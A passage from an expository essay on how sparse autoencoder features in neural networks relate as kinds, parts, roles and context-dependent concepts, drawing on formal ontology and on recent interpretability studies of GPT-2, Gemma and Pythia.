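| door | optional | 3,000 | 920 | 0.31 | 0.92 | "door" above "car" |
| sunroof | optional | 60 | 58 | 0.97 | 0.06 | "car" above "sunroof" |

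Wheels end up above cars because most pictures of cars show wheels, and many other things have wheels too. Reading that edge as a kind-of link would make a car a kind of wheel. Cars need engines just as much, but a closed bonnet usually hides them. Doors also end up above cars, even though some beach buggies have none. The direction depends on how often the part is visible when the whole is, and on how often the part appears elsewhere. Proietti and Lenci have tested the separate question of whether language models represent which things have which parts.

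### Components of a feature

A "car" feature represents cars, which have wheels as parts. A feature can also have components, but in a different sense. Suppose the direction for "red triangle" is the sum of the directions for "red" and "triangle". A red triangle has sides as parts, but it does not have redness or another triangle as a part. The relation between the concepts is kind-of, because every red triangle is both a triangle and a red thing.

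In this example, the directions being summed belong to the *broader* concepts. This resembles what Weida lists as conceptual containment, a reading of is-a in which the broader concept is part of the narrower one's meaning. The direction for a whole need not include the directions for its actual parts. For example, the "boat" direction may contain nothing of the "keel" direction. An image model can compute a "car" feature from wheel and window features in an earlier layer without the "car" direction being a sum of the wheel and window directions.

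Addition alone is also too permissive to define parthood. If "red triangle" equals "red" plus "triangle", then "red" equals "red triangle" plus the negative of "triangle". "Red" and "red triangle" would then be components of each other, which breaks antisymmetry. A useful decomposition therefore needs restrictions, such as allowing only positive weights and only a few terms from a small dictionary that many features share.

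The sparsity penalty favours composite features in a standard SAE. Suppose "red" has the direction (1, 0), "triangle" has the direction (0, 1), and a red triangle produces the activity (1, 1). Two separate features reconstruct this activity with a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "red triangle" feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of about 1.41, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can learn six features and use two at a time, while a larger one can learn all nine combinations and use one.

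### Taking features apart with meta-SAEs

Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, looked for composite features in a real dictionary, an SAE with 49,152 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of those features instead of on the network's activity. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features of its own, called meta-features, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

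A feature for references to Albert Einstein broke down into these meta-features:

| Meta-feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| science and scientists | 0.31 |
| prominent figures | 0.30 |
| cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Einstein was a scientist and a prominent figure, came from Germany, worked on physics, and had a name starting with E, but none of these is a part of him. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into components for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Android is a kind of operating system, it runs on phones, and it is presumably linked to California because Google is based there. Like a co-activation graph, a list of components can mix several relations without labeling them.

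To check the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of the meta-features active for one feature and asked it to pick that feature's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-features therefore carry information about the features they help rebuild, but the four wrong answers described random features, so recognising a broad topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

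Bart and colleagues also tried editing facts, though they tested only three cities. Replacing the "Tokyo" feature with the "Paris" feature changed the country, language, continent and currency that GPT-2 gave for Tokyo all at once. Editing meta-features allowed finer control. By removing three of Tokyo's meta-features and adding one of Paris's, they got GPT-2 to prefer French as the language and the euro as the currency, while still placing Tokyo in Japan and Asia. But the meta-features may not have done what their labels suggest. One of those removed stood for references to Japan, yet GPT-2 still placed Tokyo there. In another edit, a meta-feature for words containing "-us" was enough to make GPT-2 place Tokyo in France, which the researchers found hard to explain.

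A more general doubt is whether meta-features are basic units. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so it missed almost half of what distinguishes one feature from another. Its meta-features also resembled the features of ordinary small SAEs. When Leask and colleagues substituted the closest directions from such SAEs and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Bart and colleagues concede that a meta-SAE may find common combinations of combinations, and that one as large as the original dictionary would learn the same features again. Their results are good evidence that many features have interpretable components, but not that those components can't be decomposed further.

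Bart and colleagues relate this to two accounts of concepts in philosophy. On the containment model, a complex concept has other concepts as parts. On the inferential model, it only disposes people to draw certain conclusions. For example, thinking of Einstein may lead someone to think of Germany. Inferences can go in both directions between two concepts, so the inferential model would suggest a network with loops instead of a strict hierarchy. The experiments do not show which model is right, because a direction for "Einstein" that includes some "Germany" would be expected under either.

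### Features that fire together to build or weigh a meaning

A combination can also stay spread over several features that fire at the same time. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such groups in GPT-2 small, using SAEs with between 768 and 49,152 features, and in the larger model Gemma-2-2b. They counted how often pairs of features were active on the same token and scored each pair by Jaccard similarity. Then they deleted weak links until no connected group had more than 200 features. To see what each feature in a group contributed, they collected passages that activated the group and plotted its features' activation strengths against one another.

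Some groups of features appeared to compose a meaning together. One group in Gemma-2-2b fired on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central feature was active in all these phrases, and others specialised in phrases such as "some of" and "all of". The "some of" feature was stronger than the "all of" feature on "many of" but weaker on "almost all of". The relative strengths of these two features therefore tracked amounts that had no separate feature in the group.

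A group of day-of-the-week features in GPT-2 small poses a more serious problem for labeling features one at a time. Seven of the features each fired on one day. An eighth looked like a second "Tuesday" feature when Clarke and colleagues examined it alone, but it also fired alongside the other days' features when the token had no space before it, so the label "Tuesday" would leave out its activity on days such as "Friday".

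Other groups of features seemed to resolve an ambiguity. In GPT-2 small, one feature fired on "how" in questions such as "How did you guys meet?" and another fired when "how" expressed degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". On a phrase like "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, the activation was split between features. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the network may be representing several readings at once. This is plausible, but their only evidence is activation strengths, and they chose their examples by searching through groups for ones they could interpret.

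Two features can fire together, which creates an edge in a co-activation graph, even if neither is a kind or part of the other. The features for "some of" and "all of" both fire on "almost all of" because its meaning lies between theirs. Features for two readings of "how" fire together because the text allows both.

Clarke and colleagues found that these groups became smaller and less common as the dictionary grew. They suspect that a small SAE has to combine "red" with "circle", whereas a larger one has room for a single "red circle" feature. If so, some of the apparent composition comes from the dictionary's size rather than from the network. Groups that handle ambiguity might persist in larger dictionaries, because even if each meaning has its own feature, several must still be active for a pun.

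### Training features to be less composite

The meta-SAE and co-occurrence studies were early work on small models. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, combined the two ideas by training an SAE and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 large. Training penalizes the main SAE whenever the meta-SAE can easily rebuild a feature's direction. This penalty pushes the main SAE towards directions that are not simple combinations of shared components. Levinson then measured how strongly pairs of features co-occurred beyond chance.

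Average co-occurrence fell by 7.5 per cent compared with an SAE trained without the penalty. A single feature for "too" split into one for excess, as in "too hot", and one for addition, as in "me too". In the larger model Gemma 2 9B, a "cookies" feature split into one for baking and one for web browsers. These splits separate the senses of a word, which is useful for drawing a hierarchy, but they do not break a concept into its parts.

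The average effect is small. The mean score for how well a language model's descriptions predicted when features would fire rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6 per cent of matched features improved. The reduction in co-occurrence is also less secure than it looks. Levinson reports that four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, compared with 0.00227 for the baseline. Against those four, the reduction would be only about 2 per cent.

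Increasing the penalty did not help. At the highest setting, co-occurrence rose by 2.6 to 3.8 per cent and reconstruction became much worse. Levinson argues that some directions share components because the data share structure, as red triangles and red squares share a colour, and that forcing these directions apart misrepresents the data.

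## Roles: concepts that apply only in a relation to something else

In the scrapyard database, *car part* was a role that an engine could play. *Student*, *passenger* and *goalkeeper* are also roles. In *A Formal Ontology of Properties*, Guarino and Welty (2000) identify roles by two characteristics. A role is anti-rigid, which means that anything that plays it could exist without playing it. It is also externally dependent, which means that nothing can play it unless something else exists too.

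Guarino and Welty (2000), in *Ontological Analysis of Taxonomic Relationships*, define the second mark exactly. A concept φ is externally dependent on a concept ψ if

$$\forall x\,\Box\bigl(\varphi(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\psi(y) \wedge \neg P(y,x) \wedge \neg C(y,x))\bigr)$$

where *P*(*y*, *x*) means that *y* is part of *x*, and *C*(*y*, *x*) that *y* is what *x* consists of. Nobody can be a student without a school or course, for example. A person can't exist without a heart or a body either, but the heart is a part and the body is what the person consists of, so *person* is not externally dependent. Without those two exclusions, nearly everything with parts would count as dependent.

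A concept can be anti-rigid or dependent without being a role. Every caterpillar could become a butterfly, so *caterpillar* is anti-rigid, but it is a phase of one animal's life and does not require a second thing. Guarino and Welty label *country* dependent but rigid. When Prussia stopped being a country, it stopped existing, and only the region remained. Even having both properties may not make a concept a role. *Being loved by John* seems to have both but is hardly a role, and Guarino and Welty concede that a precise definition is probably still an open problem.

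*Biological mother* is hard to classify for a different reason. A woman can't stop being one, but she could have had no children. The concept is therefore anti-rigid only if the test is what could have been true of her, rather than what can change during her life.

### Why customers are not a kind of person

Some roles do fall under a kind. Every student must be a person, so *person* subsumes *student*. It is tempting to put *customer* under *person* for the same reason, but companies buy things too. Steimann (2000), in *On the representation of roles in object-oriented and conceptual modelling*, works through the places where a modeller might put it:

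- Under *person*: this leaves out every company.
- Under both *person* and *organisation*: a customer would then have to be both at once, and probably nothing is.
- Under *party*, a catch-all for persons and organisations: this is true, but it makes *customer* a sibling of *person* and *organisation*. Those two divide up the parties permanently, whereas any party can become a customer or stop being one.
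- Above *person* and *organisation*: every person would then be a customer.

Steimann traces the trouble to two ways of looking at the same concepts. *Customer* looks narrower because only some persons and organisations are customers at any given moment, but it looks broader because any of them could be one. Steimann therefore gives roles their own hierarchy and connects it to the hierarchy of kinds with a separate relation, "fills". Recording that *person* fills *customer* means only that persons can be customers.

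Putting *animal* under *agent* in a taxonomy is the same mistake as putting *engine* under *car part*. Guarino and Welty recommend removing the link and recording instead that every agent is either an animal or a social entity.

Steimann objects to placing any role among the kinds, but this seems too strong for *student*. The link from *student* to *person* is sound if it means that every student must be a person, not that people divide into permanent sorts as fish divide into *trout* and *salmon*.

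### The passenger puzzle

Suppose an airline carries Ana three times, Ben twice and Chen once in a year. It reports six passengers, although only three people flew. If every passenger is a person, how can there be more passengers than people? Steimann groups existing accounts of roles into three families, and each explains this differently.

| Treatment of roles | What "passenger" stands for | The airline's count | Main difficulty |
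|---|---|---|---|
| subtype | a person who is travelling | three | gives no meaning to the figure of six |
| separate entity | Ana-on-this-flight, which is tied to Ana but distinct from her | six | splits one traveller into several things |
| place in a relation | whoever fills the "traveller" place in a journey | six journeys, three travellers | a mere place has no properties of its own |

Other facts besides the count support treating roles as separate entities. An employee with two jobs has two salaries and two office addresses, and a record with one entry per person has no obvious place for them. An employer can also set the salary for a job before hiring anyone. Steimann rejects this treatment because he holds that a thing in a role is the same thing appearing in a certain context. Programmers use the term "object schizophrenia" for the confusion that results from treating the two as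 separate.

Other researchers accept the extra entities. In *Artefacts and Roles*, Vieu, Borgo and Masolo (2008) argue that a theory of roles needs both "entity stacking", which adds a further entity on top of the person, and "property reification", which treats the property of being a passenger as an entity. In *Social Roles and their Descriptions*, Masolo, Ferrario and colleagues (2004) had already included social roles, and the conventions that define them, among the things their theory describes. Including roles in this way lets a theory describe *passenger* itself, such as which rules define it, even when nobody is a passenger.

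*The role data model revisited* (Steimann, 2007) favours one of the oldest models of roles, by the database pioneer Charles Bachman. It defines a role as the union of the types of thing that can occupy a place in a relationship. *Customer*, for example, covers the persons and organisations that can be the buyer in a sale. This definition handles companies easily, and it makes the passenger puzzle fairly harmless, because six is the number of journeys.

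The puzzle matters for naming features because a feature labelled "passenger" might respond to travellers, to journeys or to the traveller's role in a journey. These are hard to tell apart in passages about boarding a plane, which usually contain all three.

### Roles as positions

*Representing Roles in a Biology Textbook* notes that linguists and logicians use the word "role" for related but different notions. One is a position that different contents can fill, such as the subject of a sentence. In "The goalkeeper thanked the student", *goalkeeper* and *student* are roles in the ontologist's sense, while subject and object are positions that the two nouns fill. If the student thanks the goalkeeper, the nouns swap positions, but the two people are still a goalkeeper and a student.

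The two senses are close when a theory treats roles as places in a relation. Steimann's example is Francis Lodwick, a seventeenth-century merchant who tried to design a universal language. Lodwick gave the act of murder two places, "murderer" and "murdered", which are also roles that people play.

If a network represents an input as a sum of directions, one for each word, the sum doesn't record the words' positions. Adding the directions for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same total for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It assigns a vector to each position and to each filler, meaning anything that can occupy a position. Binding a filler to a position means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the position's vector, which gives a grid of products. The sum of the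 grids for all the pairs represents the whole input.

For example, let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1), and let the subject position be (1, 0) and the object position (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

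"Dogs chase cats" gives a different grid, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), whereas a plain sum of the two nouns is (4, 3) for both sentences. Multiplying the first grid by the subject vector gives (1, 2), so the subject is "cats". In this example each noun gets its own column. If the position vectors had no zeros, every number in the grid would mix both nouns, but a similar calculation could still separate them as long as no position vector was a combination of the others.

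A network could also avoid the problem by having a separate direction for each pair, such as "cats as subject", but the number of directions would grow quickly. Eighty nouns in two positions would need 160 directions, while the tensor product scheme needs only 82 vectors.

### Fillers and positions in trained networks

Nobody builds tensor products into ordinary networks, but networks may learn something equivalent. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this in a study from August 2026. They fitted a formula of the form

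$$W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Bigr) + b$$

to a network's internal vectors. Here $f_i$ is a filler, $r_i$ is its position, ⊗ is the multiplication described above, and *W* and *b* reshape the grid into a vector of the right size. They then replaced the network's own vectors with the formula's output and checked whether the answer was still correct.

They began with small networks of four designs, trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When the formula recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list, the average accuracy was at least 0.973 for every combination of design and task, while a version that ignored position did badly.

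McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. They looked at the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, where a model could store a summary of what came before. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula captured the subject, verb and object perfectly. They measured this using a separate decoder that they had trained to reconstruct sentences, so the result does not establish that the language models themselves use the structure.

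To test whether a model does use it, they gave GPT-OSS-20b six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. They replaced the vectors for the whole input at every layer and let the model answer. With positions suited to each task, accuracy stayed within 2.36 per cent of the model's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

They also edited parts of the structure by subtracting one filler-position pair and adding another. For instance, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

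| Edit to GPT-OSS-20b | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| replace a number in a sum | 0.978 |
| swap the positions of two numbers | 0.978 |
| move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

Across all 31 types of edit, the average was 0.903. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vector of the word in question, replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a position worked much less well, because later words also carry information about the position. A "subject" feature may therefore also be active on words other than the subject.

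These edits could work even if the network had a separate unit for each pair. To rule that out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the formula, such as the letter C in third place, then tested it on them. If the network stored pairs as unrelated units, the formula could only guess the order of the withheld pairs, and with three of them it would be right one time in six. It did far better than that in nearly every case, although not for GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic or for one type of small network on interleaving. This is good evidence that networks combine fillers and positions systematically, though they may also have single units for some pairs.

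The study is limited because McCoy and colleagues chose the candidate positions by hand and most of the inputs followed fixed templates. A good fit also does not identify the network's exact scheme, since a formula that makes finer distinctions than the network does can fit equally well. For sentences with varied syntax, word order described the full-stop vectors better than grammatical position did. About a tenth of the edits to GPT-OSS-20b failed, which is part of why McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks only approximate symbolic structure.

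None of this bears directly on roles in the ontologist's sense. A network could track perfectly whether "Ana" is the subject of a sentence without representing that Ana can be a student only if there is somewhere to study.

### What a role predicts for features

Suppose a network has a "student" feature and a "person" feature, and it processes a story in which Ana enrols at a university, studies and graduates. If the features track their concepts, the "person" feature should be active whenever the story mentions Ana, but the "student" feature only between her enrolment and graduation. By contrast, a "trout" feature and a "fish" feature would both stay active throughout a story about the same trout.

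Co-activation counts don't show this difference, because they contain no information about which individual is which. Every student is a person, so the containment of "student" in "person" should be close to 1, just as it is for "trout" in "fish". Counts can even support the faulty link from *customer* to *person*. Suppose a "customer" feature fires on 1,000 passages, of which 930 are about people and 70 are about companies. Its containment in an accurate "person" feature is then 0.93, which is enough for an edge at a cut-off of 0.9.

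A rigidity test needs inputs that keep the individual the same and vary only the relation. If Ana's university closes, she stops being a student there even though she hasn't changed, so a "student" feature should respond. Switching off alone doesn't prove that a feature represents a role, because a "caterpillar" feature should also switch off when the animal becomes a butterfly.

A feature may also respond to words or appearances. A feature tied to the word "student" would fire on "Ana, a former student". In photographs, a "goalkeeper" feature might respond to large gloves. A picture of a goalkeeper in full kit at a bus stop would help to check this, but the researcher must first decide which relation counts, because the woman may still be her club's goalkeeper even though she is not keeping goal at the time.

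## Contextual dependence: features that need a setting in order to fire

A smile cannot exist without a face, a relation philosophers call ontological dependence. A person, by contrast, does not need a university to exist. A link from "face" down to "smile" would be neither kind-of nor part-of, because a smile is not a kind of face, nor a component of one like a nose.

Galton (2016), in *On Generically Dependent Entities*, gives the simplest definition. One thing, *a*, depends on another, *b*, if *a* could not exist without *b*:

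$$\Box\bigl(E(a) \rightarrow E(b)\bigr)$$

Here *E* means "exists". By this definition, a particular smile depends on the particular face it appears on. Other things need only something of the right type. A queue, for instance, needs people, but they can all change while it remains the same queue.

The philosopher Kit Fine argued in the 1990s that this definition is too loose. Whenever Socrates exists, so does the set containing only him, and vice versa, so the definition makes each depend on the other. The set plausibly depends on Socrates, but no fact about sets is part of Socrates's essence, meaning what he is. Fine therefore says that *a* depends on *b* if it is part of *a*'s essence that *a* exists only if *b* does. Correia (2008) explains in *Ontological Dependence* that this change makes no difference to philosophers who hold that a thing's essential properties are just those it must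 have in order to exist.

Even strict dependence does not guarantee that two features fire together. A cake depends on the eggs that went into it, but a photograph of a cake rarely shows an egg. Children need parents to be born but can outlive them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Dependence* notes. A smile needs its face for as long as it lasts, so nearly every picture of a smile shows at least part of a face. An accurate "smile" feature would therefore have containment close to 1 in "face", and changing the dataset would barely lower it. Smiles are harder than keels to tell apart from kinds, because a keel can lie in a workshop without its boat. Inheritance still separates a smile from a kind of face, since a kind of face would inherit properties such as having a nose, which a smile lacks.

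### Firing together because of a shared topic

Statistical dependence is a much weaker relation. Two features are statistically dependent if their lift differs from 1, and a lift above 1 may reflect only a common cause, such as the topic of a document.

Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 passages are about sailing. A "sea" feature fires on 950 of these and on 180 of the others. A "rigging" feature fires on 200 sailing passages and nowhere else. The two features fire independently within the sailing passages, so both fire on 190 of them. "Rigging" then has a containment of 0.95 in "sea" and a lift of 8.4. A graph with a containment cut-off of 0.9 would put "rigging" beneath "sea", although rigging is neither a kind of sea nor a part of one.

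A researcher can check for a common cause by holding the topic fixed. Among the sailing passages, "sea" fires on 95 per cent of those with rigging and 95 per cent of those without, so the lift falls to 1. The check has little power in this example because a true kind-of link would give 100 per cent instead of 95, and a few errors in either feature could hide the difference. It works better when the supposed parent is often inactive within the topic.

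Real dictionaries contain groups of features that share a topic. *The Geometry of Concepts* grouped features of Gemma-2-2b by how often they fired in the same blocks of 256 tokens, then checked where each group was active across 10,000 documents. One group was disproportionately active on code and mathematics. Features in the same group also tended to have similar directions, so a shared topic can affect geometric evidence as well as co-firing counts.

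Some of this dependence comes from the data and not from anything the network has learned, since a feature can be tied to a setting even in a network whose weights have been scrambled. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled the weights of a small language model and trained a dictionary on its activity. Many of the resulting features fired on single tokens. Others, which the researchers could make little sense of, fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code.

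### Settings that gate or strengthen a feature

A contextual trigger is a setting that makes a feature fire, or fire more strongly, without being part of what the feature represents. If a "rope" feature fires on ropes only in passages about sailing, sailing is its contextual trigger.

In an SAE, simple addition can produce either effect. Suppose the encoder's score for "rope" gains 1.0 from the word "rope" and 0.5 from a sailing context, and then loses a fixed offset. After ReLU, the strengths are:

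| Input | Offset of 1.2 | Offset of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "rope" outside sailing | 0 | 0.2 |
| "rope" in a sailing passage | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| sailing passage without "rope" | 0 | 0 |

With the larger offset, the feature fires on a rope only when the setting is present. With the smaller offset, it fires on a rope either way, and the setting only makes the response stronger.

A researcher who used only texts about sailing would miss the trigger in both cases. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar concern about the interpretability company Goodfire's finding that most neurons fire in one nameable context for one reason. How far that finding extends depends on the documents Goodfire used, and testingthewaters suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn within a single prompt.

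### Tokens, topics and predictions

Bricken and colleagues found many features that respond to one token in one setting, such as "the" in mathematical prose or "<" in HTML. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. In a small dictionary, a single feature responded to "the" in mathematical prose generally and made words such as "denominator" more likely to come next. A larger dictionary had more specific versions, including one for machine learning that made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for abstract algebra that did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

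A hierarchy could place the mathematical "the" feature under "the", under "mathematics", or under both. Its link to "the" is kind-of, since every "the" in a mathematical text is a "the". Its link to "mathematics" depends on what the "mathematics" feature represents. If that feature represents the subject itself, the subject is only a setting, because the word "the" is not a kind of mathematics. If it represents any token in a mathematical text, the link is kind-of, because a "the" in a mathematical text is one of those tokens, just as a large rock is a rock.

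Neither label may be quite right, because the feature also fires on adjectives such as "special", which often come before a noun. It could represent that a mathematical noun is about to follow. Bricken and colleagues point out that every feature in their one-layer model can be described both by its inputs and by the words it makes more likely. One feature, for example, predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". In deeper networks, a feature also affects the output through later layers, so descriptions based on output are harder to check.

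Topic features stay active over whole passages. For example, one feature in a dictionary trained on tokens fires throughout a DNA sequence. The autoencoder in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) produces such features by design, because it gives each feature a single activation strength for a whole block of 128 tokens. A language model then describes each feature, with instructions to name a shared topic, style or purpose and not to look for a trigger word. Those instructions could hide a feature's dependence on one word, so a separate check tests whether a surface rule alone could explain the pattern.

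Many features in ordinary sparse autoencoder dictionaries depend on single words. In *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), 76 per cent of features fired on at least one token given by itself. In one layer of GPT-2, most features responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens.

A feature's label may also name a setting when the feature actually fires on a word found in that setting. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features.

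Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this from sparse training. In their simplified model, a reasoning passage combines a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with content that varies across *n* dimensions and has overall size *b*. Even if the dictionary has a perfect direction for every dimension, the expected share of the varying content's squared length that it recovers is at most

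$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b},$$

where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. With λ = 0.2 and *b* = 1, the limit is 48 per cent for 100 dimensions but only 0.3 per cent for 900. The cue occupies a single dimension, so the penalty costs it far less. A feature that separates reasoning from other text may therefore have kept the cue and lost nearly everything else.

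### The argument that sparse autoencoders are topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, go further and argue that SAE features are best understood as themes. They start from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. They adapt this to a document's embedding, a single vector that represents the whole document. Each topic has a direction, and the embedding *D* is a sum of many small contributions from the document's topics, plus random noise:

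$$D = Wa + \varepsilon$$

The columns of *W* are the topics' directions, and *a* lists how much of each topic the document contains. Girrbach and Akata then ask which *a* is most probable for a given *D*. If the noise follows a bell curve and large total amounts of topic are exponentially improbable, the answer is the *a* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert a \rVert_1,$$

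where σ is the size of the noise and β controls how quickly large amounts become improbable. This has the same form as the standard SAE loss.

The derivation does not depend on the contributions being topics. Any sum of non-negative contributions with the same noise and the same probabilities would lead to the same loss, whether the contributions stood for kinds, parts or single words. An SAE can therefore be read as a topic model, but the mathematics supports other readings equally well. Also, one approximation in the derivation works when a parameter κ, which governs the total amount of topic, is large, but the final formula sets κ to 1.

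Girrbach and Akata also assume that, for a given mixture, the amounts of different topics are independent. A kind-of link violates this assumption, because a document that activates "trout" should always activate "fish" too. They acknowledge that the assumption limits their result to SAEs with independent features, and suggest extending the result to hierarchical ones.

Their experiments do show that SAEs are good at finding themes in whole documents. They trained SAEs with 3,072 features on document embeddings, merged the features into topics and listed each topic's top words. They then gave a language model five words from one topic and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54 per cent of the time on average across five collections of text, compared with 45 per cent for the best rival method and 17 per cent expected from guessing. Most dictionaries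 for language models work on single tokens, which gives features more opportunity to track individual words. The CLIP dictionary that Grandien and colleagues used is more like these SAEs, because it works on one vector for each image.

### A feature graph that looks almost free of kinds

In May 2026, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues tried to measure how many edges in a feature graph are taxonomic. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, they followed features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, language models with 160 million and 410 million weights. They trained separate SAEs on four layers of each model at seven checkpoints, from the untrained network to the final one at step 143,000. They matched features from one checkpoint to the next if their activation strengths on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

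A feature counted as a persistent carrier if it could be followed through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. The smaller model had 51 carriers and the larger one 49. Most appeared early. In the smaller model, 37 of the 51 were present by step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training.

Removing all 51 carriers at once raised the smaller model's prediction loss by 0.90 nats. Removing 49 features from the same level of the hierarchy that had not persisted raised it by 0.57 nats, and removing 52 narrow features made no clear difference. The carriers therefore matter to the model, but almost entirely because of the 19 whose meaning was unclear, many of which responded to broken characters. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the 32 with clear meanings had no detectable effect.

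Stecher and colleagues drew an edge from a broader feature (the parent) to a narrower one (the child) if containment reached a cut-off, which they chose at each checkpoint so that chance would produce at most ten edges. An edge also had to appear in at least 80 per cent of 30 random resamples of the tokens and have a lift above 2. But the formula they print for lift divides containment by the firing rates of both features, instead of the parent's alone. A child that fired on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of its parent, would then have a lift of 100, so the lift condition would exclude almost no edges.

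Stecher and colleagues classified each edge by comparing the eight tokens that most strongly activated each of its two features. They counted the edge as taxonomic if the two lists shared at least four tokens, and otherwise as predictive, meaning that one feature predicts the context in which the other fires. In what they call the scaffold, the structure built around the 51 carriers, all but about four of the 916 edges (99.6 per cent) were predictive. They conclude that the scaffold is "compositional rather than taxonomic".

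This result is less striking given a comparison in the paper's appendix, where 95.2 per cent of the 3,409 edges outside the scaffold were also predictive. The difference between the two groups is too large to be chance, but nearly every edge in the graph failed the test, whether or not it belonged to the scaffold. Ignoring the 50 most common tokens changed the share by less than 0.3 percentage points, so words like "the" do not explain the result.

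It is also unclear which edges are included in the 916. The carriers lie in three layers, in groups of 29, 16 and 6. If edges run only from an earlier layer to a later one, as the method specifies, there can be at most 734 edges between carriers. The count must therefore include edges involving other features or follow a different rule.

### Would "corgi" pass under "animal"?

A true kind-of pair, such as "corgi" and "animal", could easily fail the test. The strongest tokens for an "animal" feature might be "animal", "creature" and "wildlife", while those for a "corgi" feature might be "corgi", "corgis" and "Pembroke". The lists could have no tokens in common even if the "animal" feature fired on every mention of a corgi. And a "corgi" feature that fired on only three distinct tokens could never pass, because the test requires four shared tokens.

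Two features can have a kind-of link even when their strongest words barely overlap. Suppose an "animal" feature fires with about equal strength on 200 words, including the eight strongest words for a "dog" feature. The top eight words for "animal" are then close to a random draw from the 200, so the expected overlap with the "dog" list is 8 × 8/200 = 0.32 words, or 0.04 as a share of eight. Stecher and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.056 in the scaffold, which is about what a graph made entirely of kind-of links could produce if its broad features fired evenly on many words.

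Some evidence suggests that a network can connect a class with its members when the words differ. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained SAEs on text that left out class words such as "fish", then compared the 32 features most active on the word "fish" with the 32 that fired most often on individual fish. The two sets had 23 features in common. The overlap was 25 for reptiles, 22 for birds and 15 for mammals. The overlap doesn't establish a kind-of link, because a shared topic could also produce it, but it shows that completely different words can activate many of the same features.

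The test can also make the opposite error and link two features when neither is a kind of the other. For example, a feature for "the" in mathematics and one for "the" in physics might have nearly identical lists and fire together often enough for an edge.

An edge that fails the test could therefore still be a kind-of link, a part-of link, a role or the result of a shared topic. An example that Stecher and colleagues read by hand gives better evidence for the conclusion. They traced the features beneath one carrier, which fires on words that open a sentence, such as "Although" and "However". Those features included one for text around slashes, one for hashtags and function words, and one for past-tense verbs such as "played" and "crowned". Stecher and colleagues judged that only three of the broader features beneath the carrier were genuine specialisations. The rest were there because of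 how the tokens were distributed, as one would expect if a broad feature can become a parent just by firing often. This is a convincing case of contextual dependence, but it is a single carrier from a small model.

### Small models and briefly trained autoencoders

The 99.6 per cent figure comes only from Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards. Larger models may differ because their features may depend less on particular words. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million features in five models, found that features tied to one vocabulary item were much rarer in larger models.

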